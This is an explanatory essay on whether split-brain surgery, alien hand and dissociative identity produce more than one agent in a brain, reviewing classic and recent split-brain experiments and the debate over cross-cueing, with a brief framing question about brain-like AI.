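# Unity of agency in split brains, alien hands and dissociative identities, and what it suggests for brain-like AI

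## What would it mean for one brain to house more than one agent?

An agent is a system that acts on its own goals and information. A brain has unity of agency when everything it does deliberately is done by a single agent. Most people take this unity for granted. When someone walks to the kitchen, talks on the phone and reaches for a cup, all three actions ordinarily serve one set of goals and draw on one pool of information.

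Three kinds of case cast doubt on the idea that each brain houses one agent. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut right through the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. An alien hand makes purposeful movements that its owner does not intend. People diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder (DID) report two or more distinct identities, along with gaps in memory. These conditions have different causes, which limits how far findings about one apply to the others. Surgical records show roughly which connections a split brain has lost. An alien hand usually follows damage in one particular place, though it can also appear in the weeks after split-brain surgery. DID involves no known cut.

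The same question applies to an artificial system that copies a brain's structure or its way of generating motives. If engineers enlarged such a system or spread it over weakly linked parts, it might become several agents with different aims. Human brains are the nearest thing we have to evidence on whether that happens.

### The two hemispheres and their links

Most brain structures come in pairs, one on the left and one on the right. The largest pair is the cerebral hemispheres, whose folded outer layer, the cortex, handles much of perception, planning and language. Nerve fibres cross between the two sides in two ways. Bundles called commissures cross at the same level of the nervous system and mostly connect matching areas, while decussations cross on their way up or down to another level.

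The corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, is the largest fibre tract in the human brain. It has about 250 million axons, the long fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a University of California report. From front to back, its parts are the rostrum, genu, body, isthmus and splenium. The splenium carries fibres from the occipital, parietal and temporal cortex, which handle sight and much else. *The splenium of the corpus callosum* (Blaauw and Meiners, 2020) describes thick fibres at the very back that join the two halves of the visual field, and thinner ones further forward that link areas involved in higher-order processing. Where a surgeon stops cutting therefore affects which connections remain.

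Several smaller commissures lie close to the callosum. The anterior commissure sits below its front end. The hippocampal commissure, usually very thin in humans, lies against the underside of the splenium and connects the two hippocampi, which matter for memory. There is also a posterior commissure. Surgeons differed in how many of these they cut. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018), the Californian operations of the 1960s, called commissurotomies, cut the callosum and all three smaller commissures. Later surgeons performed callosotomies, which spared the anterior and posterior commissures and, in many patients, the splenium. The philosopher Tim Bayne also counts the massa intermedia, a bridge inside the thalamus, among the links that a commissurotomy severed, but his *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008)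 finds no pronounced difference between commissurotomy and callosotomy patients.

All of these operations cut connections between the two halves of the cortex but leave the structures beneath it in place. One of these structures, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. Pathways that cross in the brainstem also still connect the hemispheres through the cerebellum.

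Researchers can test the hemispheres separately because each mainly serves the opposite side of the body and of space. When a person fixes her eyes on a point, everything she sees to the left of it goes to her right hemisphere, and everything to the right goes to her left hemisphere. (Each eye sees both sides and feeds both hemispheres.) Fine touch, the kind that identifies a coin in a pocket, goes from each hand to the opposite hemisphere, which also mainly controls that hand. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. When someone holds a comb in her left hand, the feel of it therefore reaches the right hemisphere first, and in an intact brain the callosum carries that information to the left hemisphere, which produces the word "comb". If the callosum has been cut, she may be unable to name what she is holding.

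The crossing is incomplete. Sound from each ear reaches both hemispheres, more strongly the opposite one, and smell goes mainly to the same side. Both hemispheres also have some control over the upper part of each arm. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what split-brain patients show, describes how much the same-side hemisphere contributes to arm control as unsettled. This matters a good deal when an experimenter treats a pointing hand as one hemisphere's answer.

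Schechter observes that the whole dispute is about whether sentences like "the right hemisphere knew about the comb and the left didn't" are accurate or only a loose, human-sounding shorthand for the movement of signals.

### Subjects, agents and persons

People argued about divided brains long before anyone operated on one. In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan claimed that everybody has two minds, one per hemisphere, partly because he knew of patients who had lost almost a whole hemisphere and still functioned reasonably well. In 1860 the experimental psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, much as cutting a worm makes two worms. The psychologist William McDougall was confident that it would not. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his callosum if he ever became incurably ill, to show that his consciousness would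 stay unified, but the operation never took place.

Wigan's argument has a gap, because a part of the brain that could manage by itself need not already be a separate mind. Half of Fechner's worm can live alone, but the worm was one animal before the cut. The larger problem is that "two selves" can mean several different things, and an operation that settled the question for one meaning might leave it open for the others.

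One of them concerns experience. Philosophers use "unity of consciousness" for many related ideas; the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) lists ten and adds that there are more. De Haan and colleagues apply the idea of subject unity, which they take from Bayne, to split brains. A system has subject unity when all the experiences that arise in it belong to one subject, meaning one first-person point of view. Bayne's 2008 paper works with a related idea, that a subject's consciousness is unified when a single overall state includes all her experiences at once, such as the taste of her coffee and the word on the tip of her tongue. By "subject", Bayne means something close to the whole animal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness*, whereas de Haan and colleagues count points of view.

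Unity of agency concerns what controls behaviour, which is a separate question from whether experience is unified. De Haan and colleagues combine the two by defining consciousness in a split brain as split if each hemisphere houses "an independent conscious agent". This definition obscures a possibility they also describe, in which one agent controls the whole body but has poorly integrated experience, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. A system could also conceivably pursue two sets of goals without feeling anything. Researchers can therefore count the agents in a machine without first deciding whether it is conscious.

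Being one person is a separate matter from being one agent, and partly a social one. A person is a being whom others hold to promises and blame for breaking them. Schechter argues that ordinary life relies on an unspoken rule of one mind per person. If a friend announces a decision and then does something else, people assume she changed her mind, not that a second mind in her decided otherwise. Under that rule, two agents in one body would be two persons. But the rule is an assumption that works for nearly everyone, and Schechter thinks it fails for split-brain patients.

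Last, parallel processing alone is no evidence of extra agents. Healthy brains do it constantly, and sometimes they divide the work strictly by hemisphere. In one standard laboratory task, a volunteer keeps track of several moving objects on a screen. When the objects lie on both sides, de Haan and colleagues report, each hemisphere independently tracks those in the opposite half of the visual field, yet the volunteer seems to see them all. The hemispheres are in a sense two trackers, but neither has a goal of its own. Both follow the objects because one person agreed to follow them, and presumably both stop when that person loses interest.

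What people do with their hands can conflict with what they say even when their brains are undivided. Bayne describes an experiment in which volunteers pressed one key if they saw a target letter and another if they did not, while the display masked some of the letters. When urged to answer as fast as possible, they tended to press the correct key for a masked target and then apologise for making an error. In another task, three-year-olds sort cards by colour until an adult tells them to sort by animal instead. They typically keep sorting by colour, even though they can usually give the right answer when asked what they should be doing. Nobody concludes that the child contains two agents, because she is still following an instruction she accepted a minute earlier.

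### Five tests for a second agent

Finding two processes is therefore not enough, and neither is finding two processes that disagree. Five questions do better, provided that nobody expects one of them to do the work of all five:

1. Do the parts share information?
2. Do they choose independently?
3. Do they want different things?
4. Do they oppose each other in action?
5. Do they think of themselves as distinct?

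In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, a Brains Blog series about her book, Schechter uses an example to show how shared information bears on the number of agents. A customer emails a company's service desk and cannot tell whether one clerk or several are answering. Replies that draw on everything the customer has written suggest one clerk, while replies that reflect only the latest message suggest several. Schechter points out that several clerks could be sharing the messages, and it is also possible that a single clerk is forgetful.

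Counting the nerve fibres between the hemispheres does not tell us how many agents a brain houses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument about other animals by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Only placental mammals have extensive direct links between the hemispheres. The links are thinner in other mammals, thinner still in birds, and minimal in reptiles and fish, yet most of these animals behave as one agent.

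Whether the two hemispheres can choose independently is a more central question, and de Haan and colleagues call it pivotal. Two people who each pick numbers at random will not keep picking the same one. The researchers propose having a patient choose silently among four options and signal the choice by performing the mental imagery assigned to it, while a brain scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. The choice must be silent because both hemispheres may influence either arm. Two independent choosers with no favourites would agree on about a quarter of trials, and they would agree ten times in a row by chance in only about one in a million runs of ten.

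Steady agreement between the hemispheres in such an experiment could mean one agent, but it could also mean two agents with the same habits, or a common signal from below the cortex. Steady disagreement would be stronger evidence for two agents, so long as the experimenters could show that each hemisphere was really deciding something. De Haan and colleagues insist on that condition because a hemisphere can process information on its own without making its own decisions. Schechter similarly argues on The Brains Blog that two agents need autonomy in deciding, but that autonomy in acting is too much to ask of agents who share a body, since either would struggle to finish an action without at least the other's acquiescence.

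Schechter argues that two agents don't have to want different things. Her example is conjoined twins, who are clearly two agents and often want the same thing. Conflicting desires alone don't prove much either, because single agents often have them, as when a dieter wants cake and also wants to refuse it. Stronger evidence of two agents would be a desire that guides one part and is absent from the other.

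Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins who seem to share some sensations. In a story that Schechter relays on The Brains Blog, their parents discovered that Tatiana disliked ketchup when she tried to wipe the taste from her tongue while only Krista was eating it. A family anecdote is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, information passed freely between the girls while their preferences stayed separate, so sharing information does not rule out having separate goals.

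Open conflict, with one hand undoing the work of the other, is the most memorable evidence for a second agent and probably the easiest to misread. Agents who share a body have good reasons to cooperate, so a lack of conflict is little evidence against there being more than one. Conflict is ambiguous too, because a fault in the control of movement can make a hand move with no second goal behind it. A hand that opposes its owner is evidence of another agent only when evidence other than the conflict shows that the hand's movements serve a lasting aim.

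The parts of a brain could be wrong about whether they are distinct agents. Split-brain patients speak as one person. A patient may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something the left hand did, but never "She did it", according to Schechter on The Brains Blog. People with DID often talk about their identities as separate people. Judged by self-conception alone, a surgically divided brain would therefore contain one agent, while a DID patient's brain, which has no known division, would contain several. That might be true, but the way patients talk cannot establish it. A dog pursues goals without, as far as anyone knows, any view on how many agents it is, so self-conception probably matters more for counting persons than for counting agents.

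Independent choice and separate goals should matter most in deciding how many agents a brain houses, since an agent is something that acts on its own goals and information. Whether a brain houses one agent or two may also be a matter of degree. Schechter places split-brain patients at various points between the ordinary case of one thinker and an ideal case of two, and she thinks that at least one well-studied patient, N.G., probably does not belong with the others at the "two" end.

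## What happens when the main link between the hemispheres is cut?

Surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum in the early 1940s to treat epilepsy that nothing else would control. A seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread through the callosum to the other, and the whole body may then convulse. Cutting the callosum closes the main route for this spread, and it helped control seizures in many patients.

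The operation seemed to do these patients no harm. According to *Split Brain Syndrome*, by the science journalist Hannah Thomasy, the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis tested early patients and found that they did about as well after surgery as before it on vision, handedness and language, and had no trouble with daily life. People born without a corpus callosum also seemed to manage. Some neuroscientists suspected that the callosum, the largest fibre tract in the brain, did little more than hold the two halves together.

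Akelaitis probably missed the effects because ordinary tests gave both hemispheres the same information. A patient who can move her eyes freely looks all over the page, so each hemisphere soon sees all of it. Examiners also judge patients largely by what they say, and speech usually comes from the left hemisphere, which copes very well alone. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry favoured this second explanation in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977). In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981), he added that six months to a year after surgery, most patients would get through a first conversation, or even a routine medical examination, without anyone noticing.

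### Two lessons in one monkey

Sperry, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, called the mismatch between the callosum's size and its apparent uselessness "one of the more intriguing and challenging enigmas of brain function". From the early 1950s he and his colleagues, starting with Ronald Myers, studied the callosum in cats and monkeys. Each eye normally feeds both hemispheres, because some of its fibres cross over at the optic chiasm. The researchers also cut the chiasm, so that each eye fed only the hemisphere on its own side.

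*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes the basic experiment. Researchers covered one of an animal's eyes, taught it a task for a reward, and then moved the cover to the other eye. Animals with only the optic chiasm cut did well with either eye, so what they had learned must have crossed between the hemispheres. Animals with the commissures cut as well could not do the task with the second eye. They could easily learn it afresh with that eye, which rules out the explanation that surgery had damaged the second hemisphere.

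The hemispheres could even learn opposite things from the same experience. In 1962 Colwyn Trevarthen, working with Sperry, had split-brain monkeys look at two panels through polarising filters, so that each eye saw a different pattern on the same panel. The correct panel showed a circle to one hemisphere and a cross to the other, and pressing it released a food pellet. Repeated presses therefore gave one hemisphere evidence that circles brought food and crosses didn't, and gave the other evidence of the reverse. The monkeys tended to use one hand, and the hemisphere controlling that hand learned faster. When Trevarthen made them switch hands and restricted vision to the slower hemisphere, he found that it had been learning the opposite rule.

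So one monkey could hold two contradictory rules. It did not clearly have two goals, since both rules were ways to get the same food pellet for the same body.

Other researchers' experiments helped confirm that the cut commissures were responsible. According to Sperry, animals could still combine information from the two sides if the surgeon spared either the anterior commissure or a one-centimetre strand at the back of the callosum. Recent tests on German patients raise the possibility that sparing part of the connection has the same effect in people.

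### One trial, step by step

In the early 1960s the neurosurgeons Joseph Bogen and Philip Vogel began operating on people with severe epilepsy in Los Angeles. Bogen worked with Sperry and Sperry's graduate student Michael Gazzaniga, who designed many of the tests. Their first report, *Some Functional Effects of Sectioning the Cerebral Commissures in Man* (1962), described a 48-year-old man, W.J. His surgeons had left the optic chiasm intact, so covering one eye would not have limited what he saw to one hemisphere, and Gazzaniga needed another way to do that.

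He used the split in the visual field. The patient sits before a screen and fixes her eyes on a dot in the middle. The experimenter flashes a picture, say of a spoon, to the left of the dot, and it disappears before she can turn her eyes to it. LeDoux and colleagues give the length of the flash as about 250 milliseconds. That leaves little or no margin, because people can start an eye movement in roughly 200 milliseconds, and many experimenters use shorter flashes. If her eyes stay still, signals from the picture reach the visual cortex of her right hemisphere only.

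The experimenter can then ask her to say what she saw, or to reach behind a screen with her left or right hand and find the matching object by touch. The screen is needed because looking at the objects would let both hemispheres see them. In the classic result, she says she saw nothing, or guesses, and her right hand does no better than chance, but her left hand picks out the spoon. If the picture appears on the right instead, she says "spoon" straight away.

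Researchers can test touch without a flash by having the patient hold an object out of sight, such as the key under a table that the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*. Hearing is harder to confine to one side. Researchers have to play competing sounds to the two ears, which seems to suppress the weaker, same-side signal. In the 1970s Eran Zaidel, also in Sperry's group, found a way to test vision without flashes by mounting a tiny screen on a contact lens. The screen moved with the eye and always blocked the same half of the visual field, so a patient could study a picture for up to half an hour.

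One failure on such a test proves very little. If the patient's right hand cannot find a spoon that appeared on the left, she may simply see badly on that side. If her left hand cannot find something that appeared on the right, the hand may be clumsy. Researchers therefore compare uncrossed trials, in which the picture and the replying hand belong to the same hemisphere, with crossed trials, in which they belong to different ones. The three explanations predict different patterns:

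| Side of picture | Replying hand | Weak left hand | Poor sight on the left | Disconnected hemispheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left (uncrossed) | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Right | Right (uncrossed) | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Left | Right (crossed) | Succeeds | Fails | Chance |
| Right | Left (crossed) | Fails | Succeeds | Chance |

Only disconnection predicts success on both uncrossed trials and chance performance on both crossed ones, a pattern called the disconnection syndrome. Each hand and each side of vision succeeds once, so the fault must lie in passing information between the hemispheres. Naming a picture shown on the left is also a crossed trial, because the left hemisphere usually produces the words. A person with an intact callosum passes all of these trials.

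The method is better at showing a disconnection than at ruling one out. Good performance on uncrossed trials with chance performance on crossed ones is hard to explain except by a disconnection. But when patients do well on crossed trials, information may have crossed below the cortex, one hemisphere may have steered the arm on its own side, or the patient may have cross-cued, for instance with a small eye movement that revealed where the picture had been. Cross-cueing is particularly easy when the patient knows the answer must be one of a few familiar items.

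### Spoons, faces and words

In Thomasy's account of Gazzaniga and Sperry's 1967 study, three patients easily named objects on the right but could not name any on the left, though they could use the left hand to select the object that matched a picture on the left. Corballis (2010) notes that split-brain patients also could not say whether two items matched when one was on each side of the fixation point, or one in each hand. A patient may be able to identify each item separately, by pointing or speaking, and still not know whether they are the same.

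A later patient, J.W., known to audiences as "Joe", took part in a well-known filmed demonstration. An experimenter flashed the word "Texas" on his left, and his left hand drew a cowboy hat. De Haan and colleagues write that his spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. To draw the hat, his right hemisphere had to read the word and connect it with something associated with Texas.

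In the early 1960s, neurologists thought the right hemisphere could neither read nor understand speech, because damage to certain parts of the left hemisphere can abolish either ability. But split-brain patients could use the left hand to find an object that the experimenter described only as a "measuring instrument" or a "container for liquids", and to spell words of three or four letters with cut-out letters. Sperry recalled that this result so contradicted current doctrine that Bogen withdrew his name from the first papers on language. Zaidel later used his contact lens to measure the right hemisphere's vocabulary in two patients. The two right hemispheres scored at the level of an eleven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, each only two years below the same patient's left hemisphere. Both were much worse at reading words in a series than at reading single words.

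In 1972 Jerre Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients chimeric faces, which join the left half of one person's face to the right half of another's. The patients looked at the nose, so each hemisphere received a different half. People with intact brains see at once that such a face is a composite. According to Sperry, each disconnected hemisphere filled in the missing half and perceived a whole, symmetrical face, so the patient perceived two different faces in the same place at the same time.

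When patients had to name the face, they mostly named the person whose half-face was on the right. When they had to pick the matching face from a set, they mostly chose the person on the left, and it made no difference which hand they pointed with. If each hand carried out the choices of its own hemisphere, the right hand should have picked the face on the right. Instead, the half-face they chose depended on the type of task. That fits a brain in which whichever hemisphere is better at the task takes over the whole body. It also fits a brain with one controller that can use either of two pictures, depending on the task.

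A later test with words shows how easily observers can mistake two separate processes for one. In *Subcortical Transfer of Higher Order Information* (1995), Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga flashed pairs of words to J.W., one to each hemisphere, and asked him to draw what he had seen. His drawings often combined both words, which suggested that his brain had combined their meanings. But for "hot" and "dog" he drew a dog panting in the heat, not a frankfurter. Kingstone and Gazzaniga concluded that each hemisphere had contributed its own word to the drawing and that the two were combined only on the paper.

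### Reasons after the fact

In the 1970s Gazzaniga began to study a second series of patients, who had had surgery at Dartmouth in New Hampshire. One of them, P.S., could read with either hemisphere but at first could speak only with the left. Researchers could therefore flash a written command to his right hemisphere, watch him obey it, and then ask him aloud why he had done it. LeDoux and colleagues report that when the command was "stand up", he stood, and when asked why, he said that he had needed to stretch.

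Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, then his student, described the most famous example in their book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He had to point to the pictures that went with what he had seen, from a set in full view. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Both were good choices, since the claw had gone to his left hemisphere and the snow to his right. When they asked him to explain, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

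The left hemisphere had received the picture of the claw and could see what both hands were pointing at, but it had no information about the snow. This hemisphere did the talking, and it didn't know why the left hand had chosen a shovel. Instead of saying so, P.S. made up a reason. Gazzaniga called the system responsible the interpreter. It is a process in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for actions it did not start, so that the actions fit with everything else it has information about. He and his colleagues explained why people would have an interpreter using Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find a mismatch between what they expect and what happens unpleasant and look for ways to remove it. An action one does not remember deciding on would be such a mismatch.

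One of the simplest arguments for a single agent is that the patients feel like one person. The interpreter weakens this argument, because a left hemisphere that explains away the left hand's choices would report feeling like one person whether or not a second agent had made those choices. But the shovel doesn't establish that there was a second agent either. The experimenters set the task, and the right hemisphere may have matched snow to shovel without wanting anything of its own. People with intact brains also invent reasons for their choices, which psychologists study as postdecision rationalisation, and nobody takes this as evidence of a second agent.

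P.S. was also unusual. *A divided mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) described him as the first split-brain patient with extensive language skills in both hemispheres, and his hemispheres gave different answers when asked what job he wanted. The interpreter is easy to demonstrate in a patient whose right hemisphere can follow written commands, but most split-brain patients may not have a right hemisphere as capable as his.

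### Sperry's two minds

By 1977 Sperry was willing to say that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium". His evidence was partly the right hemisphere's abilities and partly signs that both hemispheres were conscious at once. Sometimes a patient gave a wrong spoken answer that only the right hemisphere had the information to recognize as wrong, and the patient's face looked irritated or the head shook in apparent disgust. Patients could also do two tasks at once, such as reading aloud while sorting blocks, if the tasks used different hemispheres, but tasks that used the same hemisphere interfered badly with each other.

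Some philosophers and scientists accepted that the right hemisphere had a dim awareness but denied that it had any sense of self. Sperry and Zaidel tested this with two patients, L.B. and N.G., using the contact lens to show photographs only to the right hemisphere. Both patients could point out their own portrait among similar ones. When L.B.'s picture appeared unexpectedly at the end of a series, he gave a wide, sheepish grin, although his spoken remarks showed that his left hemisphere had no information about what was in the photograph.

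The same tests showed that much still passed between the hemispheres. Emotion crossed almost at once, presumably through the brainstem, and changed the patient's tone of voice even when the patient could not say what had caused it. One patient, guessing aloud at an emotional picture, finally asked "Was it me?" and was evidently satisfied with that answer. Sperry thought the right hemisphere had heard the guess and recognised it as correct, and that some general signal of this had then reached the left.

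He qualified this conclusion because, outside the laboratory, both hemispheres hear the same sounds, feel the same touches on the face, and get much the same view through eye movements. He described the effect of surgery as in some respects "more like a twinning or doubling" of the conscious self than a division down the middle. He also left open whether a mood that reaches both hemispheres is one experience or two similar ones, and he acknowledged that there was no firm proof that both hemispheres were conscious. Several eminent contemporaries disagreed, including the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist John Eccles. They thought that a single conscious self survived the operation, based either in the speaking hemisphere or in the undivided brainstem.

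Sperry was writing mainly about consciousness, but he also credited the right hemisphere with making decisions, acting at will and preferring some goals to others, which comes close to calling it an agent. The perceptual tests give that claim limited support. They show that the hemispheres share moods but very little detailed information about what is on each side. However, an experimenter chose the task in nearly all of these tests, so both hemispheres were following the same instructions. Such tests can show that answers come from two sources, but not whether either source has its own aims.

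### How far to trust the classic results

The evidence came from very few people. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), Gazzaniga recalled that the early work began with three patients, and for decades researchers kept testing the same small group. People differ considerably in how their hemispheres divide functions, so a result from two or three patients may not hold for others.

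The split-brain patients had all lived with severe epilepsy, often for many years. Critics suggested that the disease had pushed language into the right hemisphere, which would make these brains a poor guide to other people's. Sperry proposed instead that when the left hemisphere is damaged and the callosum is intact, the left hemisphere suppresses abilities that the right hemisphere has, and that cutting the callosum releases them. He cited the limited evidence from people who had lost a whole hemisphere, and the right hemisphere's superiority at some spatial tasks, which a spread of language could hardly explain. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that right hemispheres generally have hidden skills, but it doesn't show that the typical right hemisphere can do as much as those of the most heavily studied patients.

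The researchers also could not be sure what the surgeons had cut. Gazzaniga later wrote that in the California patients the anterior commissure and callosum were only "presumed" to be severed. Brain scans eventually showed what had been cut in some patients, including J.W., whose callosum was completely divided. Even a complete cut did not always produce the classic pattern. Myers (1984), not the Myers of the cat experiments, studied two patients with complete commissurotomies who could name some simple things they had seen or felt with the right hemisphere, and could compare items across the two sides.

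Many of the early reports describe what a particular patient did in a particular session and give few counts of trials and errors. Sperry's evidence for self-awareness includes L.B.'s grin, which he called self-conscious, adding "we think" in brackets. The patients' reports of seeing "nothing" are also ambiguous. De Haan and colleagues point out that every patient tested so far can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and say where it was, so some of the early patients may have meant that they saw something but couldn't tell what. In 2017, Yair Pinto and his colleagues in Amsterdam reported that their patients could respond to a simple shape on either side by speaking or by pointing with either hand.

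## Does one agent still control the whole body?

Outside the laboratory, most split-brain patients seem to be one person. Joseph Bogen, who operated on the Californian patients, called this their "social ordinariness". According to de Haan and colleagues, some patients had strange episodes soon after surgery, but later they behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. If the operation had made the right hemisphere a second agent, one might expect the patients' families to have noticed it in the following decades.

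De Haan and colleagues think it unlikely that a conscious but mute right hemisphere would have failed to make itself known. The right hemisphere can pick out the patient's own portrait, so it doesn't seem to lack the sense of self it would need to complain. They also mention the argument that if there are two conscious minds after the surgery, there were presumably two before it, joined by the callosum, and hardly anyone believes they have two minds. This second argument is weak, because the cut could have created a second mind, as Fechner thought it would.

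Ordinary behaviour is also weaker evidence for a single agent than it seems. Nobody has observed patients' daily lives in much detail, so most of what researchers know comes from relatives and from the patients themselves, whose speech is produced mostly by the left hemisphere. Two agents who shared the same eyes, diet and forty years of memories might also rarely have reason to disagree. Researchers need to find out what controls a patient's answers when the two hemispheres have different information.

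### The Amsterdam experiments

Sperry knew of exceptions to the classic pattern of success on uncrossed trials and failure on crossed ones. But according to *Conscious unity, split perception*, an Oxford University Press blog article about the work of Yair Pinto's group, nobody before 2017 had measured how strongly a picture's position affected a patient's ability to respond with each hand and in words, and researchers had mostly described what they saw.

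Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans showed a completely severed corpus callosum. One of them, DDC, had also lost most of his anterior commissure. He had no other brain damage and his IQ was normal. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, counts five experiments, which the team ran over several years.

The patients looked at the centre of a screen while an eye-tracker monitored their gaze. A dot, a simple shape, a tilted rectangle or a picture of an object then appeared on the left or right. Depending on the task, the patient had to indicate whether anything had appeared, show where it was, match its tilt, match it to another picture, or choose its name. Patients had to pick one of the available answers even when unsure. The researchers systematically varied whether the patient answered with the left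 hand, with the right hand or aloud.

The classic account predicts the disconnection syndrome on these tasks, with spoken answers following the same pattern as right-hand answers. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of the side on which the picture appears depends on how the patient answers.

Pinto's team did not find that interaction. Both patients were fully aware of whether something had appeared on either side. They also recognised its location, tilt and identity well above chance on both sides, and did about equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. According to the University of Amsterdam, Pinto said he was so surprised that he repeated the experiments several times with extra controls.

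The side of the picture still mattered a great deal. In an example de Haan and colleagues give from the 2017 results, one patient was much better at matching a picture to another picture when it appeared on the left, and to a name when it appeared on the right. This was true whichever hand he used, and also when he spoke. The two hemispheres evidently had different strengths, as in the experiments with joined half-faces, but each hemisphere's strengths were available to both hands and to the voice.

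The patients did fail, in the classic way, to compare an item on one side of the centre with an item on the other, though they could compare two items on the same side.

The researchers also asked the patients how confident they were, because people can sometimes guess correctly about things they aren't aware of seeing. If unconscious signals explained the correct answers given with the "wrong" hand, patients should have done well with that hand only when they felt they were guessing. But on high-confidence trials, too, they were equally accurate whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech.

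In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Victor Lamme proposed a model to explain these results. They suggest that one conscious agent sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but receives the left and right halves of the field as two parallel streams that are never combined. In an essay for a general audience, Pinto compares this to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture, except that both streams are video.

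On this model, it is hard to see why one agent that sees a circle on the left and a circle on the right, and can correctly report either, would not notice that both are circles. A two-agent model avoids this problem because each agent sees only one circle, but it has to explain how the hand that belongs to one agent can report what only the other has seen.

Zohar Eviatar and Eran Zaidel had already found a similar pattern in 1994. Their split-brain patients could identify letters shown on either side with either hand, but mostly could not compare a letter on one side with a letter on the other.

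### How an answer could cross

Lukas Volz, Michael Gazzaniga and others objected that Pinto's patients could have produced these results without being single agents. They pointed to the three mechanisms that make any success on a crossed trial hard to interpret, more than one of which may operate in the same patient.

The first is transfer through subcortical structures. A good deal of evidence shows that some information crosses this way. Split-brain patients can tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. If two dots appear in quick succession on opposite sides, they see one dot moving. Brain scans show that a painful stimulus on one hand activates both hemispheres. Some of this information probably crosses through the superior colliculus. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, accept that crude information about where things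 are can cross through the midbrain, and trace the idea to Colwyn Trevarthen's work on monkeys in the 1960s.

Another possibility is that a hemisphere can steer the arm on its own side of the body. If the right hemisphere sees a dot on the left and moves the right arm to point at it, the right hand's correct answer is not evidence that the left hemisphere received any information about the dot. Volz and colleagues infer this kind of control from J.W.'s drawing of the words "hot" and "dog". His left hand drew first a fire and then a dog, although only his left hemisphere had seen "dog", so they think the left hemisphere was guiding the left hand. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, reply that there is very little evidence that same-side control is precise enough for pointing. De Haan and colleagues agree that nobody has shown that a hemisphere can purposefully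 control the same-side hand by itself, but they cite recordings from electrodes in the brain that contain similar information about the movements of both arms.

In cross-cueing, one hemisphere informs the other through the body or the outside world. For example, Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a digit in J.W.'s left visual field and taught him a version of Twenty Questions. He guessed a number aloud, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower, and he guessed again until he got it right. This looks very much like two agents helping each other, although de Haan and colleagues suggest that J.W. may have known the answer all along and used the game to find the word for it.

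Other cues are invisible to an observer. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed digits from 2 to 9, one at a time, in the left visual field of the patient L.B., who named them correctly. His response time rose linearly with the size of the digit. L.B. explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". His left hemisphere was apparently counting through the possible digits until some signal, whether a tiny muscle movement or something inside the brain, marked the right one. When only two digits were possible, he and another patient, C.C., took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name a digit on the left than one on the right.

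These mechanisms predict different results on crossed trials:

| Mechanism | Right hand points to something on the left | Patient names something on the left | Extra time on crossed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer below the cortex | Succeeds for position, less well for identity | Depends on how much detail gets through | Possibly some |
| Same-side arm control | Succeeds | Fails | None |
| Cross-cueing | Succeeds if there are few options | Succeeds if there are few options | Some, and more with more options |

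Volz and colleagues concede that same-side arm control cannot fully explain the 2017 results, because the patients also answered aloud. Cross-cueing does not easily explain the patients' speed. L.B.'s cueing was slow, but Pinto's team found no significant difference in speed between crossed and uncrossed trials when the patients pointed to a location. Volz and colleagues reply that these patients had had many years of practice. They argue that split-brain patients have every reason to get good at passing locations between the hemispheres, since a driver, for example, has to react quickly when an obstacle appears on one side. Pinto and colleagues think patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because in everyday life they can simply move their eyes.

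A combination of mechanisms could explain all of these results without a single agent. Each hemisphere might point with either arm without extra delay, and use cross-cueing or a subcortical signal to get an answer into speech. Response times for the spoken answers would be the obvious test, but Volz and colleagues complain that the 2017 paper did not report them. A delay like L.B.'s would strongly suggest that the left hemisphere was getting its information indirectly, while the absence of a delay would make cross-cueing much less plausible.

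The two groups also disagree about what the experiments found. Volz and colleagues write that on crossed trials the patient could report where something was but not what it was, as they would expect if cross-cueing carries simple messages more easily than complicated ones. Pinto's team claims above-chance recognition of identity as well, with every type of response. Part of the disagreement may be about degree, since a patient can score well above chance and still be poor at a task.

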